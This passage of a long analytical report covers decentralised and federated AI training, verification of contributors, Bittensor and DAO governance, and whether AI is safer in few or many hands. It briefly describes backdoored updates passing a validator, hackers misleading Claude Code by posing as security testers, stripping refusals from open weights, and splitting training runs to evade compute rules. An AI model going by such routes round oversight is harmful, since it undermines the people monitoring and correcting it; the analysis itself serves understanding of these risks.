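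Pati and colleagues reported a larger federation in 2022, with 71 sites on six continents and data from 6,314 patients with glioblastoma, a rare brain cancer. Their model was 33 percent better at outlining the part of the tumour that surgeons target than a model trained on only 231 public cases. This improvement mostly reflects the larger amount of data. Sheller and colleagues isolated the effect of federation in 2020 by comparing it with training on the same data in one place. With data from ten institutions, the federated model reached 99 percent of the quality of the pooled one.

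Owkin, the company in Zhang and colleagues' case study, supplied software for MELLODDY, a drug-discovery federation. Ten pharmaceutical companies that would never have shown one another their data trained models jointly on more than 2.6 billion measurements of over 21 million molecules. Each company kept the last part of its model private and shared the rest. Heyndrickx and colleagues reported that all ten got better predictions than from their own data alone. The gains were largest for predicting drug safety and how the body absorbs and removes a drug, and adding more data brought diminishing returns.

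Owkin's researchers have also used federated learning on tumour slides. Ogier du Terrail and colleagues reported in 2023 that hospitals training a model together could predict breast cancer patients' response to chemotherapy better than hospitals training one alone.

In all these projects, a lead institution or a consortium chose the model and the rules in advance, which is probably one reason they worked. The participants were identified and under contract, so a hospital that sent bad updates would have had to explain itself.

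### How DiLoCo cuts communication

Language models are a harder problem because they are much bigger. When many machines train a model together, they ordinarily exchange updates after every step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) this way would take about 5,000 years at a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits a second.

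DiLoCo, which Douillard and colleagues proposed in 2023, makes the exchanges much rarer. Each site starts with the same model, trains it for many steps on its own share of the text, and calculates the total change to the model. The sites average these changes, apply the result to the shared model as though it were one very large step, and begin again. The method is close to federated averaging, but its purpose is to reduce communication rather than to protect data.

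INTELLECT-1, a model from the company Prime Intellect, shows how much this helps. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, give its timings. The machines trained for about 38 minutes, or 100 steps, and then spent 8.3 minutes exchanging updates, so they were training for 82 percent of the time:

38 / (38 + 8.3) = 0.82

One step took about 23 seconds, so if the machines had spent 8.3 minutes on an exchange after every step, they would have been training only 4 percent of the time.

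The sites can also send less in each exchange. In Lidin and colleagues' own run, each site divided its changes into blocks of 4,096 and sent only the 64 largest from each block. Each change sent took 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so a block took 896 bits instead of 131,072 at the usual precision, a 146-fold reduction. The site keeps most of what it didn't send and adds it to later updates, so small changes in a consistent direction are eventually sent.

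Infrequent exchanges between sites lower model quality somewhat, because models trained separately for a long time diverge, and their average is not quite what joint training would have produced. Douillard and colleagues found only a small loss with up to 500 training steps between exchanges. According to Epoch AI, going from one site to eight lowers quality as much as losing a third of the compute. If that pattern continued to 10,000 sites, they would need about six times as much compute as a single data centre to train an equally good model.

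### One owner's data centres or a community's machines

Hyperscalers can use the same methods to connect their own data centres. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) therefore uses "distributed training" to mean that one organisation coordinates several distant sites, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5, and "decentralised training" to mean that a community contributes the machines and nobody is in charge.

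Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* uses "decentralised" for a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites, thousands of kilometres apart, which would avoid the need to find so much power in one place. If one company owned all the sites, the run would be distributed but not decentralised in Kryś and colleagues' terms. Low-communication training could even strengthen the largest companies by freeing them from the limits of a local power grid.

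Kryś and colleagues point out that a project can still have a centre even when strangers own the machines. All updates may pass through one server, or one organisation may assign the work and monitor the machines. In 2025 they concluded that no training system was yet fully decentralised. Training on strangers' machines also makes it harder for governments to oversee AI.

### The largest runs over the internet

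INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model from late 2024, was trained on about a trillion tokens. Up to 14 groups of machines, each with eight Nvidia H100s, took part at once, and only approved contributors could join. Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model from Nous Research, also relied on approved contributors.

Covenant-72B, which Covenant AI released in March 2026, was much larger, and anyone with suitable hardware could join its training. The training ran on Bittensor, a token network that pays contributors. At least 70 participants contributed over the whole run, with an average of 17 in each round. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the model scored 67.1 percent. INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7 percent, and Consilience scored 24.2 percent, which is no better than guessing among four options. Covenant-72B slightly beat Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which scored 65.6 percent after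 training on almost twice as much text in ordinary data centres.

The comparison with Meta's model is less impressive than it looks. LLaMA 2 dates from 2023, and developers have since learned a lot about choosing training text, so Covenant-72B's better data may have hidden a loss of performance from training over the internet. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fully controlled. Covenant-72B also scored slightly lower than Meta's model on several other tests, including one of common-sense reasoning (80.6 against 84.3). According to Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026), people would have been pleased with such a model in 2023 or 2024 but might find it old-fashioned now.

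"Open to anyone" also needs qualifying, since each participant needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, puts the rent for these at about $50 an hour and says that almost no one can join on such terms. (Cruz's company, Macrocosmos, is developing a rival system.)

Covenant AI kept a good deal of control too. It chose the design and the training text. A program called a validator scored the contributions and picked at most 20 for each round. When the model stopped improving late in the run, the developers changed the size of its training steps. The updates travelled through storage from a single company, Cloudflare, so an outage there could have interrupted the run wherever the chips were.

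*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) trained Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters, by splitting it into seven stages. Each contributor's machine held one stage, did its part of the calculation and passed the result on. Passing results between machines normally requires very fast connections, so Agora compressed the messages about a hundredfold. Over 40 days, 330 machines took part, most of them with consumer graphics cards. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times without stopping the run. For the same raw computing power, Agora processed 63 percent as much text as a data centre with H100s.

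Avraham and colleagues argue that nobody owns such a training run, because no contributor ever has the whole model. But a single component, the Authorizer, admits machines and assigns them to stages. Their company, Pluralis Research, also hosts the services that save copies of the model during training, so it could presumably have assembled the whole model.

Macrocosmos used the same general idea for Orion-100B, which has 100 billion parameters. The size is misleading, because the run lasted about two days and covered only 1.1 billion tokens. A common rule of thumb is that a model needs about 20 tokens per parameter, or 2 trillion for Orion-100B, which would take seven years at the run's average speed of 9,000 tokens a second. Macrocosmos also provided all 48 chips itself, in five American data centres. Cruz describes the run as a test of the system, and it was useful for showing that training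 was about 65 percent as fast as with the same chips in one place.

Plans to train larger models have been slow to materialise. In April, BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) reported that the part of Bittensor behind Covenant-72B would attempt a model more than ten times its size. Covenant AI left the network that month. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* reports Covenant AI's allegation that one co-founder controlled Bittensor, and The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) reports his denial. The same part of the network has since produced Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, a much smaller model, through an open competition. Its planned successor has 110 billion parameters, but greyAll's *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis* describes a version that has random initial weights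 and has not yet been trained.

### The distance to the frontier

A standard estimate of the compute for training is six operations per parameter per token. For models that use only some of their parameters at a time, only the active ones count. INTELLECT-1 therefore took about 6 × 10²² operations (6 × 10 billion × 1 trillion). The same formula gives the rest of this table:

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (10²² operations) | Who supplied the machines |
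|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 | Approved contributors |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 29 | Approved contributors |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 48 | Anyone with eight B200s |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 | Mostly the public |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 0.07 | The developer |
| Marin (not an internet run) | 23 billion active | 18 trillion | 248 | A donor |

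Marin is a model whose development anyone can watch online. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) says that a foundation set up by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Lori Huang donated the compute. This single gift to a non-commercial project provided about five times as much compute as Covenant-72B used. For a group that mainly wants an open model, finding a donor may be easier than coordinating strangers.

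Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest training runs conducted over the internet had used about a thousandth of the compute used to train Grok 4, xAI's frontier model. The compute used in such runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training. If both trends held, internet runs would catch up with frontier training in about five and a half years.

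The runs in the table suggest slower progress. Covenant-72B used eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 and came out about 15 months later. That is growth of roughly fivefold a year, no faster than at the frontier. None of the later internet runs in the table is bigger. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but the gap with the frontier has probably widened during 2026.

Epoch AI thinks the main obstacle is getting enough chips, since better compression could make much larger runs technically possible. It considers two precedents. Folding@home, a project in which volunteers' computers simulated proteins, could at its peak have done about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, about 40 times what Covenant-72B used. The Bitcoin network uses about $30 billion of equipment, enough in principle for a frontier run. But Bitcoin pays its participants, and Folding@home attracted volunteers because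 it helped medical research. Epoch AI concludes that training runs over the internet are unlikely to reach the frontier this decade, though they may produce useful open models some way behind it.

Training over the internet may work better for post-training, much of which consists of having the model attempt problems and scoring its answers. Separate machines can do this with a slightly outdated copy of the model, so they don't have to wait for one another. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2 this way from an existing model, with more than 800 machines contributing. However, Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the original model, possibly for reasons unrelated to the network. Prime Intellect then trained INTELLECT-3, a larger project, in a conventional data centre.

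### BlockTrain

Most training runs over the internet change how machines communicate but not how the model learns. In ordinary training, a signal about the model's mistakes travels backwards through every layer, so each part of the model depends on all the others. Toth and Oprisa (2026) try to remove this dependence in *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*. They divide the model into blocks and give each block its own task, which is to recover the correct answer from a version with random noise added. Some blocks train with heavy noise and others with light noise. The finished model starts from pure noise, and each block in turn removes some of it.

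A contributor therefore needs only enough memory to train one block. On Wikipedia text, BlockTrain had a perplexity of 3.9, close to the 3.7 of an ordinary model trained on the same task. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely characters the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

That result came from a single machine. The test over the public internet used three machines, with one block on each, and a coordinator that handed out the blocks and collected the updates. Perplexity reached about 6.1 after 12 rounds. Toth and Oprisa present this as a check that the system works over a real network, and the test was too short to show much about quality. It also had no backup for a block if its machine disappeared.

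Toth and Oprisa's comparison of block sizes is more worrying for the idea. They kept the model at 12 layers and varied how finely they divided it. In short runs, three blocks of four layers reached a perplexity of 9.0, while twelve blocks of one layer reached a worse 15.3. At least at this tiny scale, the model gets worse as more people share it in this way. Larger blocks would avoid the problem, but contributors would need bigger machines.

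### Running a model on pooled machines

A finished model can also be too large for any one participant's machine. Petals, an earlier project, runs large models on volunteers' computers by giving each computer a few layers. This is difficult because language models normally produce one token at a time, and every token has to pass through all the machines.

Toth and Oprisa measured the delay with three machines in different places. An ordinary model produced about 2.8 tokens a second, so a 128-token answer would take 45 seconds. BlockTrain refines the whole answer at once, so it needs only one trip through the machines. It took 0.34 seconds for an answer of the same length. They tested sizes up to 75.8 billion parameters, although the largest produced only eight tokens at a time.

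These models were untrained and filled with random numbers. That is fine for measuring speed, but the test can't show whether a large BlockTrain model would give good answers in a single trip. The ordinary model also ran without the techniques that let a model produce several tokens per trip.

Reliability is also a problem, because the model works only when every machine holding a part of it is available. If a model is spread over ten volunteers' computers and each is available 99 percent of the time, the whole model is available only 90 percent of the time (0.99¹⁰). Keeping two copies of every part raises this to 99.9 percent if the copies fail independently, but it doubles the hardware. A hospital would also have to trust strangers with information from its slides, so it would probably prefer a pool of hospitals it knows.

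### Checking strangers' work

Participants who are paid for computing have a reason to fake the work, and others may want to sabotage the model. When Macrocosmos opened its training system to the public in June 2025, the system collapsed almost immediately, which Cruz blames on overload and attacks.

The simplest check is to redo some of the work. If a checker repeats a random 5 percent of jobs, someone who fakes 50 jobs has a 92 percent chance of being caught at least once (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). This adds only 5 percent more computation, but being caught hardly matters if a cheat can return under a new name. Different chips also round numbers differently, so an honest machine's answer may differ slightly from the checker's, and the checker has to allow some margin.

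Covenant-72B used a test that needed less computation and was based on results. The validator measured the model's error on a small sample of text before and after applying a participant's update. A useful update should reduce the error. The validator also compared the improvement on text assigned to that participant with the improvement on other text. A larger improvement on the assigned text suggests that the participant trained on it rather than copying a neighbour's update. Because testing everyone in every round would take a lot of computation, the validator tested a few participants at a time and kept a running ranking.

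This test can detect idleness and copying, but it is not designed to find backdoors. An update could make the model better at ordinary text and also teach it to behave badly when a particular phrase appears. The validator would probably give such an update a good score. A hospital that wanted to use the finished model would still have to test it for safety.

Agora's Authorizer verifies that a new machine is running the approved program before admitting it. Cryptographic proofs could in theory go further and show that a calculation was correct without repeating it, but Singh and colleagues regard verification as one of the field's open problems.

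All these checks give power to whoever runs them. Covenant-72B's validator chose which updates entered the model, and Agora's Authorizer decides which machines can contribute. Singh and colleagues propose having a network of well-resourced "super-nodes" enforce the rules. Hospitals would then not depend on a single checker, but a small group would still decide whose work to accept. The hospitals would need some way to replace members who abused that position.

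## Do networks governed by tokens stay decentralised?

Most networks governed by tokens don't stay decentralised, and many were never very decentralised to begin with. A token network records its rewards and votes on a blockchain, and bases them on how many digital tokens each participant holds. Such networks appeal to people because strangers can share work and decisions without having to trust a central operator. In *Counterweights and Complementarities*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) describe blockchain as a counterweight to the concentration of AI in a few large companies, but concede that using it doesn't guarantee decentralisation.

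### What the technology replaces

A blockchain is a record that many computers each keep a copy of. They add entries in batches called blocks, and each block contains a code calculated from the block before it, so altering an old entry would break all the later links. The computers also need a way to agree on the next block. In Bitcoin, they compete to solve a puzzle that takes a lot of computation. The winner adds a block and earns new coins, but the others reject the block if any payment in it is invalid. This system replaces a central record-keeper, such as a bank.

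A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that runs automatically when certain conditions hold. It replaces the administrator who carries out the rules. For example, a contract could pay a hospital one token for every slide it adds to a shared training set, and no manager could delay the payment.

A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, is a group that controls money or software through smart contracts and changes its rules by voting instead of through a board of directors. *Slaying the Dragon*, a review of research on DAOs by Balietti, Saggese and colleagues (2025), reports that most give one vote per token, not one per person. Voting on the blockchain incurs fees, so many DAOs vote on an ordinary website instead. Someone then has to carry out the result, and might not.

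None of these tools can verify that the information people enter is true. A blockchain can prove that a hospital reported 94 percent accuracy on 3 March and that nobody has changed the report since, but not that the hospital ever tested the model. *SoK*, a survey of blockchain-based AI (Lui, Sun and colleagues, 2024), makes a similar point about poisoned training data. A permanent record helps auditors, but it can't keep the bad data out. Somebody still has to judge the work, and Bittensor, the network behind Covenant-72B, tries to divide that job among many participants.

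### How Bittensor turns scores into rewards

Bittensor consists of subnets, each a small market for one kind of AI work, such as answering prompts or training a model. A subnet's owner defines the task, participants called miners do it, and validators score the results. Holders of the network's token, TAO, can stake it, which means they lock it up in support of a validator in return for a share of that validator's earnings. By default, 18 percent of a subnet's rewards go to the owner, 41 percent to the miners, and 41 percent to the validators and their supporters. The network issues about 3,600 TAO a day, half as much as before the first of several planned halvings in December 2025 (Weiss, 2025).

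Not everybody can be a validator. Bittensor's *Emissions* explains that a subnet normally accepts scores only from the 128 participants with the most stake, and only if they have at least 1,000 tokens' worth. Each validator divides 100 percent among the miners. About every 72 minutes, a procedure called Yuma Consensus combines the scores. For each miner, it finds the highest score that validators with at least half the stake were willing to give, and cuts any higher score down to that level. It then weights the scores by stake. The same page gives an example:

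| | Stake | Miner A | Miner B | Miner C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validator 1's scores | 40 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Validator 2's scores | 35 | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| Validator 3's scores | 25 | 10% | 20% | 70% |
| Highest score allowed | | 20% | 30% | 30% |
| Share of miners' reward | | 26% | 41% | 33% |

Only validator 1 gave miner A more than 20 percent, and it has less than half the stake, so its 60 percent is cut to 20 percent. Miner A's weighted total is then 40 × 0.2 + 35 × 0.2 + 25 × 0.1 = 17.5. The totals for B and C are 27.5 and 22, so A receives 17.5 / 67, or 26 percent of the reward. Without the cut, A would have received 33.5 percent.

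This stops validators with a minority of the stake from inflating a friend's score, but not those with a majority. If validator 1 had 60 percent of the stake and the others had 25 and 15 percent, its score for A would stand. A's share would double to 52 percent and C's would fall to 12 percent, although nobody's work or opinion had changed.

The procedure can also penalise a validator for being right before the others. Suppose C did the best work and only validator 3 noticed. Validator 3's score of 70 percent still counts as 30 percent. Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus* describes the system as rewarding validators for agreeing with one another's subjective scores, weighted by stake. Validators who spot a good miner early can earn more if the others later agree, but a cautious validator may prefer to guess how the largest validators will score.

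The network also has to divide rewards among subnets. Until February 2025, its 64 largest validators decided how. The division now depends mainly on the market price of each subnet's own token, and a newer rule further favours popular subnets. Under the default settings, a subnet with twice a middling share of demand keeps 89 percent of its weight, while one with half that share keeps 11 percent. The first subnet therefore earns 32 times as much as the second, with four times the demand.

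Because token prices affect a project's rewards, a rich investor can reduce its income by selling. When Covenant AI left Bittensor, its founder, Sam Dare, accused the network's co-founder Jacob Steeves of suspending its rewards. The Block reported that Steeves denied having the power to do so, but said he had sold some of the tokens of Covenant AI's three subnets, which he said were not running. He said the sales came to less than 1 percent of what he had invested in Dare's teams and affected rewards in the same way as anyone else's would. Even if his account is accurate, large holders have an influence over projects that small holders lack.

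### Who can change Bittensor's rules

The Opentensor Foundation holds all three keys that control changes to Bittensor's software, according to Bittensor's *Governance*. Token holders have no vote on the blockchain. A body called the Senate used to vote on proposals, but the developers have removed it. According to Bittensor's older documentation, it had twelve seats, open only to participants with more than 2 percent of all stake. The Nakamoto coefficient for rule changes is therefore at most 3, and it is 1 if Dare is right that Steeves effectively controls all three keys. Steeves did not address that allegation in the reply that The Block reported.

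Steeves has promised to move governance onto the blockchain and dissolve the foundation, according to TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor’s Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet*. Bittensor's *Governance Plan* (2026) describes the new system, which was still in development when the page was last updated in August. About twenty selected people could make proposals. Each proposal would need approval from two of the three current key-holders' seats, and a group of up to 32 other voters could then cancel it. Half of this group would be large stakers and half owners of leading subnets.

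This would be a weak check on the three. A proposal would take effect automatically unless at least 51 percent voted against it within a day or two, so anyone who didn't vote would in effect be voting yes. Ordinary holders of TAO still wouldn't have a vote.

### How concentrated Bittensor's stake is

*Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) has the most detailed measurements, based on daily records of 121,567 wallets, or accounts, in 64 subnets from March 2023 to February 2025. Lui and Sun both work for FLock.io, another decentralised-AI project, so they have an interest in finding fault with Bittensor. In the median subnet, the richest 1 percent of wallets held 90 percent of the stake and received 24 percent of the rewards. In more than half the subnets, fewer than 1 percent of wallets held a majority of the stake.

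The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is much less alarming, with a median of 886 out of 10,000, less than half the level at which American regulators call a market highly concentrated. Both results can be true because 1 percent of a large subnet is still many wallets. If a subnet has 2,000 wallets and the top 20 share 90 percent of the stake equally, the index is only about 405, and it takes 12 wallets to make a majority. A typical subnet is therefore more like an oligopoly than a monopoly.

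Stake does not simply keep gathering in fewer hands. Lui and Sun found that older and larger subnets were less concentrated, with the index levelling off near 800 after about six months, which is what twelve or thirteen equal owners would produce. The true number of owners could be lower, since one person can have several wallets. But a validator's stake can include tokens that belong to many supporters, so ownership may be more widely spread than control.

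Lui and Sun's other main finding is that rewards follow stake more closely than quality. For validators, the correlation between stake and reward was between 0.80 and 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect match. That link is mostly by design. For miners, the correlation was between 0.50 and 0.80, while their rewards had a correlation of only 0.10 to 0.30 with performance.

The result for miners is weaker than it looks, because it measures performance by a "trust" score, which Bittensor calculated from how much of a miner's total remained after the cuts. This score reflects agreement among validators rather than the quality of the work, so a miner whom every validator rated equally badly would have had perfect trust and very little pay. It is also unclear whether large stakes lead to high rewards. A miner's own stake isn't in the formula for its reward, so successful miners may have large stakes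 because they kept their earnings. Lui and Sun have shown that stake and reward are correlated, but they haven't shown that good work goes unpaid.

All these figures predate the February 2025 switch to market prices, which Lui and Sun expected to affect decentralisation. Their test of miners' performance can't be repeated in the same form on current data, because the network no longer calculates trust scores for miners.

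### Why voting power gathers again

DAOs in other fields show similar patterns. Balietti and colleagues cite an analysis of 342 DAOs in which voters who each cast more than 5 percent of the votes on a proposal together held 76.2 percent of the voting power. Turnout averaged 6.3 percent, compared with 70 to 80 percent in ordinary corporations. In another study, turnout had fallen to 1 or 2 percent in the latest votes examined.

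Voting power becomes concentrated partly because insiders and early investors often get a large share of the tokens at the start. Anyone with enough money can also buy votes later. In 2024 a large holder known as Humpy accumulated tokens of Compound, a lending service, and used them to pass a proposal sending 30 percent of its reserves to a vault under Humpy's control. Votes can also be borrowed. The attacker who stole $182 million from the Beanstalk DAO in 2022 took out a loan to get enough voting power to approve the transfer, and repaid it within the same transaction.

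Rewards can make large holders more powerful over time, but only if they keep a larger share of their rewards than others do. When everyone earns 10 percent a year and keeps it, all the shares stay the same. Suppose instead that one investor starts with 30 percent of the stake and reinvests every reward, while everybody else spends theirs. For every 100 tokens staked at the start, the investor's 30 grow to 78 after ten years and the others still have 70, so the investor has a majority. Small holders with bills to pay are presumably more likely to sell their rewards.

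Low turnout reduces the number of tokens needed to win a vote. If a DAO has a million tokens and holders vote with only 10 percent of them, 50,001 tokens are enough to win, or about 5 percent of the total. Most small holders have little reason to study a proposal whose result they almost certainly won't change. Some delegate their votes, but delegates can abstain too. In November 2026, two representatives on the Cardano blockchain, EMURGO and Yoroi, announced that they would abstain on most requests for treasury money until they stepped down. Holders had entrusted them with the votes of 601 million tokens (DRepTalk's *EMURGO and Yoroi plan to deregister as DReps on 30 November*).

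The people who build a DAO also tend to stay influential, although they seldom control it outright. In a study of 872 DAOs that Balietti and colleagues cite, contributors had enough votes on average to decide matters alone in 7.5 percent of them. Contributors may also know more than other voters about what is coming. Another study found that people who managed proposals made abnormal returns of 9.5 percent by trading the tokens, while other voters made no significant short-term gains.

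Still, outsiders can measure all this only because the votes and balances are public, and they couldn't do the same for decisions inside a private AI company. DAOs can also work well for simple, temporary purposes. ConstitutionDAO raised more than $40 million within days to bid for a copy of the US Constitution. After it lost the auction, contributors could reclaim their money through its smart contract, which required very little judgement from anyone.

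### The attack on The DAO

Replacing managers with code also creates a single point of failure. In spring 2016 an investment fund called The DAO raised about $150 million worth of ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, from thousands of people who would vote on what to fund. On 17 June an attacker began draining the fund and took about 3.6 million ether, roughly a third of its money.

The fault was that the contract paid an investor's withdrawal before updating their balance. Suppose an attacker has 100 ether in the fund. The contract checks the balance and sends 100 ether, but the receiving account is a program that immediately triggers another withdrawal. The recorded balance is still 100, so the contract pays again. After thirty payments, the attacker has received 3,000 ether.

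Thousands of computers ran this contract, but that did not protect the investors from a common-cause failure, because every computer executed the same mistake. The blockchain worked as intended and recorded the withdrawals as valid because they followed the code.

A waiting period of several weeks kept the attacker from spending the ether. In July, Ethereum's developers released a new version of the software that moved the money to a contract from which investors could get it back. Most of the network adopted it, which showed that the supposedly unchangeable record could be changed if enough of the people running it agreed. A minority refused on principle and kept the original record, now called Ethereum Classic.

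Designers have faced the same dilemma since. A contract that nobody can alter can't be repaired, but whoever is able to repair it holds some of the power that the contract was meant to remove. Bittensor's three keys carry this risk, but they are also the quickest way to fix a serious bug.

Faults in code can affect votes as well as money. In August 2026, token holders on Solana, another blockchain, approved a rule change with 67.00 percent support, just above the required 66.67 percent. EconoTimes' *Solana Governance Vote Backs Faster Disinflation After Bug Fix* (2026) reports an estimate that the earlier, flawed voting software would have counted 66.65 percent, too little for the proposal to pass.

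### Caps, quadratic voting and identity

Lui and Sun suggest capping how much of each wallet's stake counts. They simulated a cap at the 88th percentile of wallets by stake, with any stake above that level ignored. In the median subnet, the share of wallets needed for a majority rose from between 1 and 2 percent to about 20 percent. But they applied the cap to past data, when nobody had a reason to avoid it. If the cap were in force, an investor could avoid it by spreading the same tokens over many wallets.

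Quadratic voting has the same weakness. Casting *n* votes costs *n*² tokens, so one vote costs 1 token, two cost 4 and ten cost 100. People can still express a strong preference, but each extra vote is more expensive than the last. Suppose that a large hospital has 4,900 tokens, 39 smaller ones have 100 each, and all of them spend everything on one decision:

| Method | Large hospital's votes | Other hospitals' votes | Large hospital's share |
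|---|---|---|---|
| One token, one vote | 4,900 | 3,900 | 56% |
| Quadratic, one account each | 70 | 390 | 15% |
| Quadratic, large hospital uses 49 accounts | 490 | 390 | 56% |
| Quadratic, large hospital uses 4,900 accounts | 4,900 | 390 | 93% |

Under quadratic voting, the large hospital loses its majority if every participant uses only one account. If it splits its tokens across 49 accounts, it regains the majority, and with 4,900 it has far more power than it had under one token, one vote. Computer scientists call this use of multiple accounts a Sybil attack. Quadratic voting therefore does harm in a network where new accounts are anonymous and easy to open.

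Quadratic voting is more promising where voters' identities are known. Democrats in Colorado's House of Representatives used it in 2019 to rank spending bills, with 100 credits each, and no legislator could register twice. This shows that people can use the method, but not that it led to better spending. Economists have proved that it gives efficient results in large groups under certain assumptions, including that voters do not collude.

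Networks can also base votes on reputation, which people earn through past work and can't sell. This shifts power to whoever judges the work. Reputation can also compound. Lui and colleagues describe a project, Fraction AI, in which contributors with a high reputation get priority and larger rewards, which presumably helps them stay ahead. Many projects use some form of reputation, but that isn't evidence that it keeps control widely spread.

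AI might help with low turnout. Balietti and colleagues suggest that agents could alert their owners to important proposals, or vote on their behalf as instructed. Turnout would rise, but if most holders used the same company's agent, that company could have more influence over the result than any investor.

Verified personhood addresses fake accounts by checking that each account belongs to a different person. The company behind World, for example, scans people's irises. This makes one person, one vote possible and quadratic voting safer. However, somebody has to do the verifying, and they could wrongly exclude real people or admit fake accounts. People can also sell or lend their accounts, which a scan at registration can't prevent.

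Forty hospitals wouldn't need anything so elaborate, because each has a licence and an address and can't easily pose as several hospitals. But hospitals that know one another could agree on one vote each and keep the results in a shared log, without issuing a token.

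## Is AI safer in a few hands or in many?

AI is probably safer in a few hands when one mistake could do great and irreversible harm, and safer in many hands when the main danger is that the people in charge will abuse their power. The same models create both dangers, so people who agree that AI is risky can still disagree about who should control it. The argument is mostly about frontier models. Few people would worry if forty hospitals each had a copy of a model that recognises tumours, but more would worry if each had a model that can find flaws in any hospital's software.

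### Monitoring, correcting and withdrawing a model

When a company runs a model on its own servers, every request passes through them. The company can look for signs of misuse, close accounts, and retrain the model if it gives criminals too much help. In an emergency, the company can switch the model off for everybody at once.

Anthropic used some of these powers in September 2025. According to a report it published that November, its monitoring detected hackers using its coding agent, Claude Code, to attack about thirty companies and government agencies. The company believes the Chinese state sponsored the hackers. It cut the campaign short by closing their accounts, and it warned the victims. But the hackers had already broken into a few of the targets, after telling the model that they were doing legitimate security tests.

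If the hackers had run an open-weight model on their own machines, no company would have seen their requests. The developer of such a model can publish a safer version but can't make anyone install it or delete the old one. Anyone who has the weights can also retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests.

Some control is still possible after a model's weights are released. Kryś and colleagues point out that running a large model for many users takes specialised chips, which are mostly in big data centres and cost more than most people can afford. A government can order a data centre to stop running a dangerous model, even if the model's developer has no way to stop it. This wouldn't work if thousands of volunteers ran the model together on their own machines, because there would be no obvious person to give the order to. People who build decentralised AI call this the "no off-switch"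 problem, and in 2025 they had no clear solution.

Training could become harder to control too. Some rules apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute, which works if regulators can see how much a developer has used. A developer could evade these rules by splitting a training run among several cloud providers, so that each saw only a small job. Methods that let distant machines exchange updates less often make this easier. Kryś and colleagues think that cloud providers could detect split runs by comparing their records, but that work on such monitoring is too slow.

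### The unilateralist's curse

A second argument for few hands applies even if everyone means well. Imagine that 100 laboratories have each developed the same dangerous model, and that each has an independent 1 percent chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe to release. The chance that at least one of them releases it is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.63

or 63 percent. If only one laboratory had the model, the chance would be 1 percent.

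When each member of a group can act alone, a harmful action becomes more likely as the group grows. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this the unilateralist's curse. In its model, everyone wants to do what is best for the world, but each person's estimate of an action's value contains a random error. If the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, one person has a 16 percent chance of mistaking the action for a good one. The chance that at least one person does so is about 50 percent with four people and 82 percent with ten. Even if the group's average estimate is accurate, the action goes ahead when the most optimistic member thinks it is good.

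One of their historical examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a few European rabbits in Australia in 1859 because he thought they could do little harm. Many other people could have introduced wild rabbits but hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and ruined large areas of farmland.

The unilateralist's curse also applies in reverse, when any one participant can block a good decision. Suppose a shared diagnostic model needs an urgent correction and any of forty hospitals can veto it. If each hospital has an independent 2 percent chance of wrongly doing so, the correction fails 55 percent of the time (1 − 0.98⁴⁰). Giving everyone a veto prevents rash decisions but can also leave a dangerous fault in place.

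Both calculations assume that people act on their own opinion without considering what the others know. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* shows why a rational person would not do this. Its main example has 15 people who are each right 75 percent of the time about whether an action is beneficial. Suppose they are laboratories considering the release of a model that is, beforehand, equally likely to be beneficial or harmful. A laboratory that favours the release should realise that its decision matters only if none of the others releases the model. If the other 14 are holding back because they all think the release is harmful, the chance that the laboratory is right is about one in 1.6 million.

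It doesn't follow that every laboratory should always hold back. If they all did, their silence would reveal nothing about their opinions, and each would have reason to trust its own judgement again. The best policy when they can't communicate is for each laboratory that favours the release to go ahead about 15 percent of the time, chosen at random. The table applies the article's assumptions to this and several other ways of deciding:

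| How 15 laboratories decide | Chance of releasing a harmful model | Chance of withholding a beneficial one |
|---|---|---|
| Each acts on its own opinion | 99% | Almost 0 |
| Any one can veto | Almost 0 | 99% |
| Each allows for the others' likely doubts | 43% | 18% |
| One laboratory decides for all | 25% | 25% |
| Majority vote | 1.7% | 1.7% |

Putting one laboratory in charge is much better than letting all 15 act alone, but a majority vote is better still. The unilateralist's curse is therefore a reason to stop participants from acting alone, which either a central manager or a binding group vote can do. It is a strong argument against releasing dangerous weights to everybody, but a weak one against decentralised management in which nobody can impose a decision on the rest.

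It is hard to make the vote binding. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five countries that could each alter the world's climate. Four agree to vote and accept the result, while the fifth wants a vote but intends to go ahead whatever the result. An AI developer might do the same, especially if it would profit from the release. Voting also works less well when voters make the same mistakes. If all 15 laboratories rely on one flawed safety test, they will probably all vote the wrong way.

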